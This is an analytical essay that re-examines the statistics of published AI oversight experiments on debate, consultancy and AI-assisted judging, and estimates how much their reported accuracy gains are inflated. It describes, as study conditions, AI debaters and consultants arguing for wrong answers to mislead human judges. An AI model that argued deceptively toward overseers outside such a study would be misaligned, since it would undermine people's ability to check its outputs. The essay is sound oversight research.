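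Van Zwet and colleagues derived a prior from their 23,747 medical trials. They divided each trial's estimate by its standard error and fitted a mixture of four bell curves, all centred on zero, to the results. Random error contributes a variance of one on this scale, so they subtracted one from each curve's variance to get the distribution of true signal-to-noise ratios. The resulting curves have standard deviations of 0.64, 1.38, 2.18 and 5.56, and account for 32%, 31%, 30% and 7% of trials.

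This prior shrinks the 10-point gain, which has a standard error of 5, to about 6.4 points. It shrinks strong results proportionally less than weak ones, unlike a single bell curve. A 20-point gain with the same standard error would keep 81% of its size, compared with 64% for the 10-point gain. This is because the larger gain is more likely to come from one of the wider curves.

Using this prior for debate assumes that debate experiments resemble medical trials in the ratio of true effect to standard error. Van Zwet and colleagues expect objections to treating any new trial as one more draw from such a broad collection, and they present their method as a supplement to other analyses. The prior is also symmetric around zero. That suits trials where the order of the two treatments is arbitrary, but researchers usually have a reason to expect debate to help.

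For small studies, a more important assumption in the simplest version of the method is that the signal-to-noise ratio is unrelated to the standard error. Under this assumption, a larger standard error implies a larger true effect. The median ratio of 0.84 corresponds to a true effect of 4.2 points when the standard error is 5, and 8.4 points when it is 10. In medicine this makes some sense, because researchers plan smaller trials when they expect larger effects. In oversight research, the budget often determines the sample size, so testing debate on fewer leases is no reason to expect a larger effect.

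If an experiment estimates a 10-point gain with a standard error of 10, the prior borrowed from medicine reduces the estimate to 5.6 points. A normal prior centred on zero reduces it to 5 points if the prior's standard deviation is 10, and to 2 points if it is 5. The medical prior therefore probably reduces estimates from the smallest experiments too little.

### Estimating the gain conditional on significance

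Conditional estimation corrects for the significance filter and needs no prior. It treats the published estimate as a draw from only the significant results and finds the true gain that best explains it. The usual version uses maximum likelihood, which gives the true gain at which the average significant estimate would equal the published one.

With a standard error of 5 points, an estimate must be at least 9.8 points from zero to be significant. If the true gain were 2.5 points, significant estimates would average 10 points, counting the few negative ones with their minus signs. The conditional estimate for a 10-point result is therefore 2.5 points. The table compares the methods for three results with this standard error.

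| Raw estimate | Prior spread of 5 | Prior spread of 10 | Medical-trial prior | Conditional on significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 16.1 | 19.7 |

Conditional estimation greatly reduces estimates near the threshold but barely changes those far above it. A raw estimate of 20 points, if far above the threshold, stays near 20 even if every earlier experiment suggests that such gains are rare.

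The corrected estimate also depends on which results get published. The estimate of 2.5 points is based on the assumption that researchers publish significant results in both directions. If they published only significant gains, the published results for a method with no effect would show an average gain of 11.7 points, so a published gain of 10 would be unusually low. The same calculation would then give a true effect of about −115 points, which is impossible because accuracy can't change by more than 100 points. P-uniform is unstable for the same reason when published results are close to the significance threshold.

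Conditional estimation also assumes that nobody would have seen the result if it had missed significance. That is doubtful for debate experiments, since several null results have been made public. If a team would have published regardless of the result, conditioning on significance corrects for a selection that never happened. Shrinkage still applies, because an estimate can be implausibly large even without this selection.

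### Whether the prior decides the answer

One objection to shrinkage is that the corrected estimate depends on the prior. Two readers with different priors could estimate gains of 5 and 8 points from the same study, and someone who dislikes debate could choose a prior with a spread of 2 points and reduce the gain to 1.4. Critics make the same complaint about the assumed effect in a design calculation.

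A reader who takes the raw estimate as the best guess is also using a prior. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* explains that a flat prior, which treats every possible effect as equally plausible, gives a corrected estimate equal to the raw one. If judges start at 70% accuracy, debate could change their accuracy by anywhere from −70 to +30 points. Few people who have read the earlier experiments would accept a flat prior over that range, because it gives only a 10% chance that debate changes accuracy by less than 5 points in either direction and a 40% chance that it lowers accuracy by more than 30.

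The reply is a strong argument against treating a raw estimate as a neutral best guess, but it does not justify any particular prior. Reporting the raw estimate as a record of what happened requires no prior. Later researchers need the raw estimates because, if they pooled estimates that others had already shrunk, they would correct for the same noise twice.

Researchers can make the prior harder to abuse by choosing it before they see the result, justifying it with other experiments, and showing how the corrected estimate changes under a wider and a narrower prior. The choice also matters less as the data become more precise. With 16 times as many items, the standard error in the example would fall from 5 points to 1.25, and the two priors would shrink a 10-point estimate to 9.4 and 9.8 points.

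## How far published debate gains may be inflated

Most of the evidence that debate helps people more than consultancy comes from three experiments with human judges: Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024), and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). In all three, debate came out about ten percentage points ahead of assigned consultancy. But the experiments differ in size and design, so some of these gains are probably more inflated than others.

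The zero-centred prior with a spread of ten points suits these studies better than the one with a spread of five, because the experts in each experiment had sources that the judges could not read. The results under the narrower prior show what a more sceptical reader would conclude.

The 2023 study used GPT-4 as its AI debater, the 2024 study mainly GPT-4-Turbo, and the 2025 study GPT-4o, all of which have since been superseded. Even a perfectly measured gain would describe only debates between those models. The main 2023 result is an exception because its debaters were people.

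### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues asked judges about science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. They chose questions that most readers got wrong when they had only 45 seconds to look at the story. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. A consultant could write twice as much, so a round had the same maximum length in both protocols. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

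Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). These results are consistent with counts of 130 out of 154 and 71 out of 96, which give a gain of 10.5 percentage points. The standard error of that gain is about 5.3 points if every verdict is independent.

With that standard error, only gains above about 10.5 points are significant, so the estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. The p-value would have been 0.06 if debate judges had got one more question wrong, or 0.07 if consultancy judges had got one more right.

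The 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points, but the top of that range is unrealistic. Some of the questions were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys, and the researchers estimated that even an ideal judge would score only about 92.5%, so debate could hardly have beaten consultancy by more than 18 or 19 points.

If the true gain is ten points, a study of this size has 46% power, and its significant estimates exaggerate the gain by a factor of 1.5 on average. If the true gain is five points, power falls to 15% and the exaggeration ratio rises to 2.6. If it is two points, power is 7%, the exaggeration ratio is 6.3, and about one significant result in seven would wrongly favour consultancy.

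The published estimate is among the smallest that could have been significant, so it is exaggerated by less than these averages. If the true gain is five points, the estimate is about 2.1 times the true gain, and if the true gain is ten points, the estimate is nearly right.

### The robustness checks

In the first of two main checks on their assumption that verdicts were independent, Michael and colleagues compared the variance of verdicts within stories with the overall variance. If verdicts were strongly grouped by story, the variance within stories would be lower. In human debates it was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall, and in human consultancies it was 0.19 and 0.20. There is no sign of strong grouping, but with only two or three sessions per story, the check could easily miss moderate grouping.

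A mixed-effects model that gave each judge a separate level of skill implies that a typical judge would be right about 86% of the time in debate and 75% in consultancy (p = 0.0487). The model accounts for the possibility that better judges happened to do more of the debates. But it uses the same 250 verdicts, so it does not make the estimated gain more precise, and the result is still borderline significant.

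Neither check accounts for timing. The team collected debates from February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the pool of participants changed in between. By the time of the regular feedback sessions, participants had much experience with human debates but were still learning how to handle consultancies, which probably favoured debate. But the consultancy judges had more months of general practice with such questions. The net bias could go either way, and calculations of random error don't capture it.

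The evidence from the same sessions that debate saved judges' time is much stronger than the evidence that it made them more accurate. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies took 4.0. The difference of 1.3 rounds is about five times its standard error, so selection for significance can hardly have inflated it.

### The arms with AI debaters

The same study had human judges assess 87 debates and 76 consultancies by GPT-4. The judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. The difference of about −2 points has a standard error of 6.4 points and a 95% interval from roughly −15 to +10, so it is unclear whether debate raised or lowered accuracy in this setting.

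This result does not show that debate fails in general, because GPT-4 was a poor debater. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it clearly worse than people at answering its opponent. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which makes consultancy easier to judge.

The data barely support the more ambitious conclusion that Michael and colleagues drew from the four arms, which was that accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy as debaters became more skilled, going from GPT-4 to people. If true, this would be very good news for oversight, because debate's advantage would grow as AI systems improve. But the rise in debate is about 6 points with a standard error of 5.3 (p ≈ 0.24), and the fall in consultancy is about 6 points with a standard error of 6.4 (p ≈ 0.32). Even the difference between debate's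 gain with people and its gain with GPT-4, about 12.5 points, has a standard error of 8.3 and a p-value of 0.13.

Judges did better when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), but this difference is probably noise as well. If the 76 consultancies were split about evenly, the 13-point difference has a standard error of about 9. The researchers may still be right in suggesting that catching the AI in a clumsy lie gives a judge more certainty than an honest consultant ever can.

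### Was the effect disappointingly small?

In an online discussion after the paper came out, a critic argued that the researchers would have called debate promising whatever they had found. The critic noted that the paper reported a significant difference between only one pair of its four arms, with a p-value of 0.04, and asked whether the researchers had adjusted for multiple tests. The critic was skeptical of debate but had still expected a larger effect.

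One of the researchers replied that they sincerely regarded the result as positive. They had not corrected for multiple tests because human debate against human consultancy was their primary comparison, and they had expected a clear difference there from the start. The sample was small because each debate took about two hours of people's time. The knowledge gap was also small, because the story takes only half an hour to read, and a persistent judge can get a lot of information out of a dishonest consultant. Another participant in the discussion noted that some of the same researchers had already published two null results on debate, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that they would spin their findings.

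The reply about multiple testing is reasonable if the comparison was fixed in advance. Four arms make six pairs, and correcting for all six would raise the p-value to about 0.25, but that correction is meant for researchers who would have made whichever pair came out significant their main result.

Both sides gave the estimated effect size too much weight. A gain of ten points with an interval from zero to 21 is too imprecise to show whether debate's effect is disappointingly small or respectable. The researcher's reasons for expecting a modest gain also suggest that the true gain in this experiment was below ten points. They suggest that debate could do better where the gap in knowledge is wider, but this experiment did not test that.

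Another co-author argued that more careful judges could raise debate accuracy to at least 90%. The two best judges, both co-authors, were right in all 36 debates they judged. Those debates made up nearly a quarter of the debate arm, and without them debate accuracy would be about 80%. Dropping the two judges from debate alone would be unfair, because they also judged in the other arms, with less success. Still, in a study with 19 participants, a good part of a ten-point gain can depend on two people, and these two knew the experiment's purpose.

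### Forty-seven questions and 953 verdicts

Khan and colleagues used the same collection of stories but had AI models do all the arguing. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidates and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, with a limit of 900 words. People read a finished transcript in the static version and could ask questions between rounds in the interactive version.

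Each of the 21 judges received all 47 questions, and the researchers collected 953 of the 987 possible verdicts. Every question got four to eight verdicts under each of the four protocols. If the verdicts were spread evenly, each protocol had about 238.

Across the static and interactive versions combined, judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The standard error of this ten-point gain would be 2.4 points if all 953 verdicts were independent. The published p-values are 0.001 for the static version and 0.048 for the interactive one, which correspond to gains of roughly 11 and 6.5 points if the tests treated verdicts as independent.

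The verdicts were not independent, because about ten people judged each question with debate and another ten with consultancy. In the static version, judges of the same question could also read the same transcript. When an AI debater arguing for the correct answer chose bad quotations, which was the most common cause of error in debates, it could mislead several judges at once.

An analysis in the appendix gives a rough idea of how strong this grouping was. When Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. A simple majority of five judges would be right about 99% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, and about 94% of the time if verdicts on the same question had a correlation of 0.2. Weighting by confidence works better than a simple majority, so the comparison is loose, but the correlation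 was probably not much above 0.2.

With a cautious value of 0.2, the design effect is about 2.8, which raises the standard error of the combined gain from 2.4 to 4.0 points. The gain is still significant, at 2.5 standard errors from zero. If the true gain is ten points, a study with this standard error has 71% power and an exaggeration factor of only 1.2. If the true gain is five points, power falls to 24% and the exaggeration factor rises to 2.0.

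The evidence for a gain in interactive debate is weaker. With the same correlation, a gain of 6.5 points has a standard error of about 4.4 and a p-value of about 0.14. The interactive gain is also compatible with the static one, so the result does not show that debate stops helping when judges can ask questions. The researchers also reported that asking questions did not improve accuracy in debates, since both versions scored the same. But with about 238 verdicts in each version, the data are compatible with a difference of about six points in either direction, or more if the verdicts are grouped.

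### Evidence that supports the 2024 gain

In the five weeks before the main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with 16 or 32 questions each, changing prompts, models and word limits as they went. Six of these compared debate with consultancy, and debate did better in all six. If there were no true difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 64.

Picking the setup that looked best may have inflated the gains in these experiments, but not in the main test, which used new questions. The team also had little room to stop the main test when the results looked favorable, because each judge had a fixed batch of 47 questions. This limits the concern raised by one of the test's listed aims, which was to get statistically significant results in all protocols and might suggest that the team would have continued until it got them.

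AI judges were also more accurate after debates than after consultancies. With the strongest debaters, the best AI judge was right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies, and debate also led to higher accuracy on a larger set of 400 questions. Results from AI judges are only a rough guide to human gains, but they make it less likely that debate's advantage on the 47 questions was due to chance.

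The gain from debate depends on which models are debating. In a further experiment with 519 human verdicts, Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and judges became less accurate in debates. The weaker models were also less persuasive as consultants.

### The larger gain over unaided judges

The abstract of the 2024 paper compares debate with people who saw only the question and the two answers. These people scored 60%, so debate's advantage was 28 points, nearly three times its advantage over consultancy.

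This comparison is imperfect because the 480 unaided verdicts came from a separate experiment on 24 other questions, and some questions are easier to guess than others. If verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.3 in the unaided arm and 0.2 in debate, the standard error of the gain is about 6.3 points. In the most extreme case, where everyone gives the same verdict on each question and only the number of questions counts, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the gain would still be 2.5 standard errors from zero.

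This gain is certainly not a product of the significance filter, but it is not very informative about debate, because only the debate judges saw evidence from the story. The prior suggested earlier for such comparisons, centred on 20 points with a spread of ten, would shrink the gain only slightly, from 28 points to about 26. Consultancy alone gave people 18 points over unaided judging, so only the remaining ten points can be credited to hearing a second expert.

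### COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people who already had opinions about COVID-19. From 650 survey respondents, the researchers picked 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Judges gave a verdict on a claim, went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, and then gave a final verdict. The study used 121 claims, and the researchers analysed 448 sessions for each protocol.

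Debate's ten-point advantage in final accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 points and a p-value of about 0.001 if the sessions are independent.

Judges completed between six and nine sessions per protocol on average, so verdicts from the same judge may be correlated, but this appears to add little uncertainty. One of the paper's models, which allowed for differences between participants, estimated how much debate's advantage depends on a judge's beliefs. The interval around that estimate is only about 3% wider than it would be if verdicts were independent, probably because most judges took part in both arms and differences in their skill cancelled out. The model did not allow for differences between claims. If verdicts on the same claim had a correlation of 0.1, then with nearly four verdicts per claim in each arm, the standard error would rise to about 3.6 points.

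By this measure it is the most precise of the three studies. Significant estimates would exaggerate a true gain of ten points by a factor of only 1.1, and a true gain of five points by a factor of 1.9.

The bigger problem is how judges were selected for the debate arm. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates based on thoughtful engagement and well-argued reasoning. The debate judges were therefore a better group than the consultancy judges, and they had more practice.

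Selection of this kind can produce a gain even if debate does not help. If judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of ten points, the best three quarters will average about four points more than the whole group. The researchers did not select directly on accuracy, so the actual advantage was probably smaller, but it may still account for a noticeable part of a ten-point gain. More sessions would not have reduced this bias, and neither shrinkage nor the exaggeration ratio corrects for it.

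The first verdicts, given before any help, allow a partial correction. They were 63.2% accurate in the debate sessions and 61.4% accurate in the consultancy sessions. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points and consultancy lowered it by 1.4, so the difference in improvement is 8.3 points, with a standard error of about 3.7. This comparison removes the debate group's initial advantage in knowledge but not any advantage in weighing arguments, which is closer to what the researchers selected for.

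The 6.9-point improvement within the debate arm avoids the problem because it comes from comparing the same people's verdicts on the same claims before and after a debate. About 26% of verdicts changed during a debate. The formula for paired verdicts gives a standard error of 2.4 points, which puts the improvement nearly three standard errors from zero. However, people might have improved simply by spending another eleven minutes on the claim. This is less likely because the consultancy sessions took about as long and produced no improvement.

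The estimated effect of consultancy itself is −1.4 points with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be positive or negative. One of the paper's captions gives a p-value below 0.01 for this effect, which is inconsistent with these figures. The same caption gives a p-value below 0.01 for debate's advantage among sceptics, but the main text gives 0.2.

### Mainstream judges and sceptics

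The abstract stresses that debate's advantage was larger among judges with mainstream beliefs (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points). The standard error is about 4.5 points in each group, or slightly more if verdicts on the same claim tend to agree, so only the mainstream judges' gain is clearly significant.

These results do not show that the two gains differ. The difference is 10.5 points, with a standard error of 6.3 and a p-value of about 0.10. A direct test of the difference in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gave a p-value of 0.13. If true gains in such groups typically differ by about five points, the best estimate of the difference is around four points. The two groups' gains would then be roughly 12 and 8 points, before any correction of the overall gain.

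About half of the mainstream gain also came from consultancy lowering judges' accuracy, rather than from debate raising it. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, lowered accuracy by 7.4 points among mainstream judges but raised it by five among sceptics. Debate therefore improved accuracy by about 14 points more than consultancy did among mainstream judges, but by only two points more among sceptics. The groups differed in how they responded to a single adviser, although the abstract presents this as a difference in how much debate helps.

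### Climate claims

The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human verdicts on climate change claims to those on COVID-19 claims. Its abstract gives debate's advantage over consultancy as 4–10% across the two topics. The gain on COVID-19 was ten points, so the gain on climate change was presumably about four.

A four-point gain would need a standard error of no more than about two points to be significant. If the climate sample was about as large and as accurate as the COVID-19 sample, its standard error was over three points and its p-value was around 0.2. The climate result is still useful because it was reported alongside a larger one rather than left out. Weighting the two topics equally puts debate's advantage at about seven points.

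A drop from ten points to four is the kind of change the winner's curse would produce when researchers follow a striking result with another test. The drop is also well within random error, and the topics may differ in how much people already know about them.

### Which gains hold up

The table lists the comparisons of debate with assigned consultancy. The standard errors account for the grouping of verdicts where the sections above estimated its effect. The exaggeration ratios are calculated for assumed true gains of 10, 5 and 2 points, and the last two columns show each estimate after shrinking it towards zero.

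| Comparison | Reported gain (points) | Standard error | Exaggeration if true gain is 10 | If 5 | If 2 | Shrunken gain, spread of 10 | Shrunken gain, spread of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 10.5 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Khan and colleagues, both versions | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19, all judges | 10.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
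| Same study, mainstream judges | 15.2 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 12.5 | 8.2 |
| Same study, sceptics | 4.7 | 4.7 | not significant | not significant | not significant | 3.8 | 2.5 |

The direction of the overall gain holds up in all three studies. Even under the narrower prior, the probability that debate beats assigned consultancy is about 91% for the 2023 result, 97% for the 2024 result and 99% for COVID-19 claims, though that last figure ignores how the judges were chosen. The size of the gain is less certain. The shrunken estimates range from about five to nine points, and the COVID-19 estimate should probably be lower. If it were based on the 8.3-point difference in improvement instead of the raw gain, it would be 7.3 points under the wider prior and 5.4 under the narrower one.

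The three studies agree closely on a gain of about ten points, but how strongly this supports a true gain of that size depends on what went unpublished. If the true gain were only five points, significant estimates from studies with these standard errors would average about 13, 10 and 9 points, not far from the published gains of 10.5, 10.0 and 10.1. Assuming that only significant results are published, the conditional method gives estimates of about 2.7, 4.6 and 7.5 points for the true gains.

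Such a strict filter seems unlikely here. If the true gain were five points, the three designs would have had 15%, 24% and 28% power. To get one significant result from each, researchers would have needed about 14 attempts on average, and about 11 of those would have had to go unpublished. Experiments with human judges take months and are difficult to hide. The null results from 2022 were published, and so was the non-significant 8.9-point advantage over consultancy that Carro and colleagues measured. The conditional estimates are therefore probably too low, and the shrunken ones are a better guide.

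The data do not establish several narrower findings, including that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics and that its advantage grows with the skill of the debaters. They are also consistent with GPT-4's 2023 debates being either better or worse for judges than its consultancies. Debate's advantage in the interactive version of the 2024 experiment is no longer significant after a modest allowance for grouping. The gain on climate claims is too small to distinguish from zero unless the climate sample was much larger than the COVID-19 sample.

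## How far published assisted-judging gains may be inflated, and whether their sign holds

Published effects of assisted judging vary more than those of debate. One small experiment found gains of 18 and 28 percentage points, while a larger, preregistered one found a slight loss.

Bowman and colleagues reported that chatting with an AI model raised people's accuracy from 57.2% to 75.4% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that often need specialised knowledge, and from 48.6% to 76.8% on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. People with the model's help also scored about ten points higher on each task than the best the researchers could get from the model alone.

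Each human score is an average over four people who answered the same 100 questions, about 400 verdicts in total. The table gives one standard error assuming their verdicts were unrelated and another assuming all four always agreed.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error, unrelated verdicts | Standard error, identical verdicts | p-value, identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted against unaided, MMLU | 18.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 0.006 |
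| Assisted against unaided, QuALITY | 28.2 | 3.3 | 6.5 | below 0.001 |
| Assisted against best model result, MMLU | 9.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| Assisted against best model result, QuALITY | 9.9 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 0.02 |

Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the gains over unaided judging. The same people worked in both arms, so differences in their general ability cancel out. The model may have helped some of them more than others, and four people give only a rough estimate of the average benefit. But even if the standard deviation of the true benefit across people were ten points, the MMLU gain would still be significant in the worst case.

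Some inflation is still likely. If verdicts on the same question were correlated at 0.3, the standard error would be about 4.5 points. A prior centred on zero with a spread of ten points would shrink the two gains to about 15 and 23 points.

The paper's introduction mentions an improvement of up to 36 points, the largest of four comparisons. That gain comes from pooling the four people's answers to each QuALITY question, weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 50% to 86%. On MMLU, the same pooling raised accuracy by only 12 points, from 66% to 78%. The MMLU gain has a p-value of about 0.06 with one pooled verdict per question.

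### The margin over the best model result

The ten-point margin over the model is less secure, because differences in people's ability no longer cancel out in that comparison. If people's true assisted accuracy had a standard deviation of five points, the average of four people would typically miss the general average by 2.5 points. Adding this error to the worst case in the table gives a p-value of about 0.05. With a more realistic correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same question, the standard error is 3.9 points and the p-value is about 0.01.

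If the true margin were five points, a study with that standard error would exaggerate it twofold on average. In past experiments, people working with an AI usually did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, which is another reason for caution. A prior centred on zero with a spread of five points shrinks the estimated margin to about six points.

The margin also depends on how well the researchers prompted the model, because a better prompt would reduce it even if people's scores stayed the same. On MMLU, the model scored 57.2% when asked directly. It scored 65.6% when it saw five solved examples and answered after choosing the best of 20 attempts at reasoning through the question. Comparing people with the higher score was fair to the model, but Bowman and colleagues suspected that automated prompting could do better, because fairly simple questioning strategies had worked for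 their participants.

Chance differences in question difficulty also affect the comparison. The model answered the full set of questions, while people in the assisted arm answered only 100 drawn from it. If those 100 happened to be easy, only the people's score would have risen. Comparing both on the same 100 questions would have removed most of that error.

### The two people left out

Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from the MMLU group and one from the QuALITY group. Without help, the person dropped from MMLU scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. The person dropped from QuALITY scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. The researchers had a good reason to drop them, because sandwiching requires judges who do worse than the model, and these two outperformed it on their own. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought the two were unusually good at trivia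 and speed-reading.

Even so, dropping the best unaided scorer lowers the unaided average and so raises the apparent gain, though luck accounts for little of this. If all five people had been equally able, the highest score would have beaten the average by about six points by chance, and dropping it would have lowered the average by only 1.4 points. The actual gaps were 27 and 40 points.

The exclusion has a greater effect on which people the gain describes. If the model would not have changed the two excluded people's accuracy, the average gain across all five would be about 15 points on MMLU and 23 on QuALITY. If its help would have lowered their accuracy by ten points, the averages would be 13 and 21. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving these people out makes it harder to notice when assistance fails. A separate qualifying test before the experiment would have let them choose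 suitable participants without using the scores they reported.

### Deferring to the model when unsure

Participants told Bowman and colleagues that it helped to cross-examine the model, for example by resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that on MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong (p = 0.013). They were most accurate when they sent none. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

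Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. As a rough calculation, people who know the answer to 43% of these four-option questions and guess on the others will score about 57%, as the unaided participants did. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they will score 75.6%, almost exactly what the assisted participants scored.

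The calculation generously assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer, and that the model does as well on questions people find hard as on others. But it shows that an 18-point gain doesn't require anyone to catch the model in a mistake.

The transcripts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if the conversations help. The tests also treat the 399 conversations as independent, although they all come from four people discussing the same 100 questions, so the p-value of 0.013 is probably too low.

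Deferring when unsure makes the gain harder to interpret but doesn't make its size less reliable. A repeat with thousands of questions could find the same 18 points. But the gain would shrink as models came to know everything their judges know, because the judges would then have nothing to add. It would therefore provide little evidence about whether people can oversee a model that knows more than they do.

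### Two arguments, two measures and two signs

Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments on questions that few of their participants could answer unaided. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 Turbo about four questions each. The model's answers were right on three of the four.

People who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time (p = 0.003). People who first read AI-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly below the model's accuracy (p = 0.37). The two groups of people differ by only four points, with a standard error of about 3.3 if verdicts are independent, so the arguments could have helped, had no effect or been slightly harmful.

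By a second measure, the Brier score, people did worse with the arguments. The Brier score is the squared error of the probabilities people assign, so lower is better. It was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (p = 0.006). People who read the arguments trusted the model less, which helped them on questions the model got wrong but also made them less confident in answers that were usually right. Whether the arguments appear to help or harm therefore depends on whether researchers count correct verdicts or score probabilities.

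### An experiment that found no benefit from guidance

The main experiment tested whether an AI model can help people check its own answers. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks.

The participants first used a slider to say how likely each option was. They then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The guidance group also saw six questions, written by the same model, that they could research to check its answer. Everyone updated the slider, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave a final probability.

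The researchers calculated in advance that 106 people would give them 90% power to detect an improvement of about 8 percentage points, or four more correct answers out of 48. That implies a standard error of about 2.6 points. The results imply one of about 1.0, which gives 90% power to detect a difference of just over three points. The experiment was far more precise than planned because participants' scores varied little. Most people followed the model most of the time, and anyone who always accepted its answer would have scored exactly 75%.

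The guidance group was right 73% of the time and the control group 74% (p = 0.19). The p-value and the spread of scores imply a difference of about −1.3 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −3.3 to +0.7. On these 48 questions, the guidance almost certainly did not raise accuracy by the eight points the researchers had planned to detect.

The interval would be wider for new questions, because guidance may help on some and mislead on others. If its effect had a standard deviation of ten points across questions, the standard error would be about 1.7 points and the interval would run from roughly −5 to +2.

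One likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the model gave poor guidance. For the 12 questions it got wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to only 55% for those it had marked as high priority. Participants also tended to grow more confident in the model's answer during their research, whether or not it was right, because they found nothing that clearly contradicted it.

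### What stopping after the first wave would have reported

For practical reasons, Recchia and colleagues planned to recruit participants in two waves. The table shows their three preregistered measures. Two use log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability given to the correct answer to the probability given to the wrong one. Log odds are zero when the correct answer is given 50% and about 1.1 when it is given 75%.

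| Measure | Wave 1 (67 people), guidance / control | p | Wave 2 (39 people), guidance / control | p | Both waves, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% / 74% | 0.027 | 75% / 74% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Final log odds | 1.05 / 1.33 | 0.029 | 1.32 / 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Rise in log odds | 0.92 / 1.19 | 0.018 | 1.15 / 1.13 | 0.87 | 0.09 |

If the researchers had stopped after wave 1, they would have reported that AI guidance makes people worse at checking AI answers, supported by three significant results. All three results come from the same people's probabilities on the same questions, so they are not independent confirmation, though they would have looked like it. The estimated loss of accuracy would have been about 2.8 points, roughly twice the loss in the full data.

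An honest team might well publish after the first wave because it has run out of money or regards the question as settled. If guidance makes no difference, a team that stops when the first wave is significant and otherwise runs the second has about an 8% chance of a significant result, instead of 5%. Preregistering two waves protected the researchers against this.

### A wrong sign or a real difference between the waves

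The estimated loss of 2.8 points in wave 1 has a standard error of about 1.25 points. The Type S formula gives how often a study this precise would get the sign wrong if guidance actually helped a little.

| True benefit of guidance (points) | Power | Type S error | Chance of a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | 28% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 13% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 13% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

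A sign error is a serious possibility only if the true benefit is below about one point. Such a benefit would hardly be worth the extra reading. If guidance helped by four or eight points, the wave 1 result would be close to impossible.

The probability that wave 1's estimate has the wrong sign depends on which true effects, including harmful ones, were plausible beforehand, so it also differs from the Type S error. With a prior centred on zero and a spread of five points, the probability that guidance helps is between 1% and 2% after wave 1, but about 10% after both waves.

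The wave 1 estimate may also have had the right sign but exaggerated the effect. If the true effect was a loss of 1.3 points in both waves, a study like wave 1 would have 18% power, and its significant results would exaggerate the loss 2.4-fold on average. The wave 1 estimate itself would be about 2.2 times the true loss.

Another possibility is that guidance did real harm in wave 1 and none in wave 2, because the conditions changed. Recchia and colleagues thought the instructions and incentives in wave 1 were deficient, and made unplanned revisions to both. Participants in wave 2 earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They could also stop researching early, whereas those in wave 1 had to spend any remaining time checking claims in the AI's answer.

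The change in timing may be the most important difference between the waves. In wave 1, participants were told to start their 20-minute timer before they opened the question, so reading the six suggestions used up research time that the control group kept. In wave 2, the timer started after they had read everything. The suggestions could therefore have really lowered performance in wave 1, and a negative estimate there need not be a sign error.

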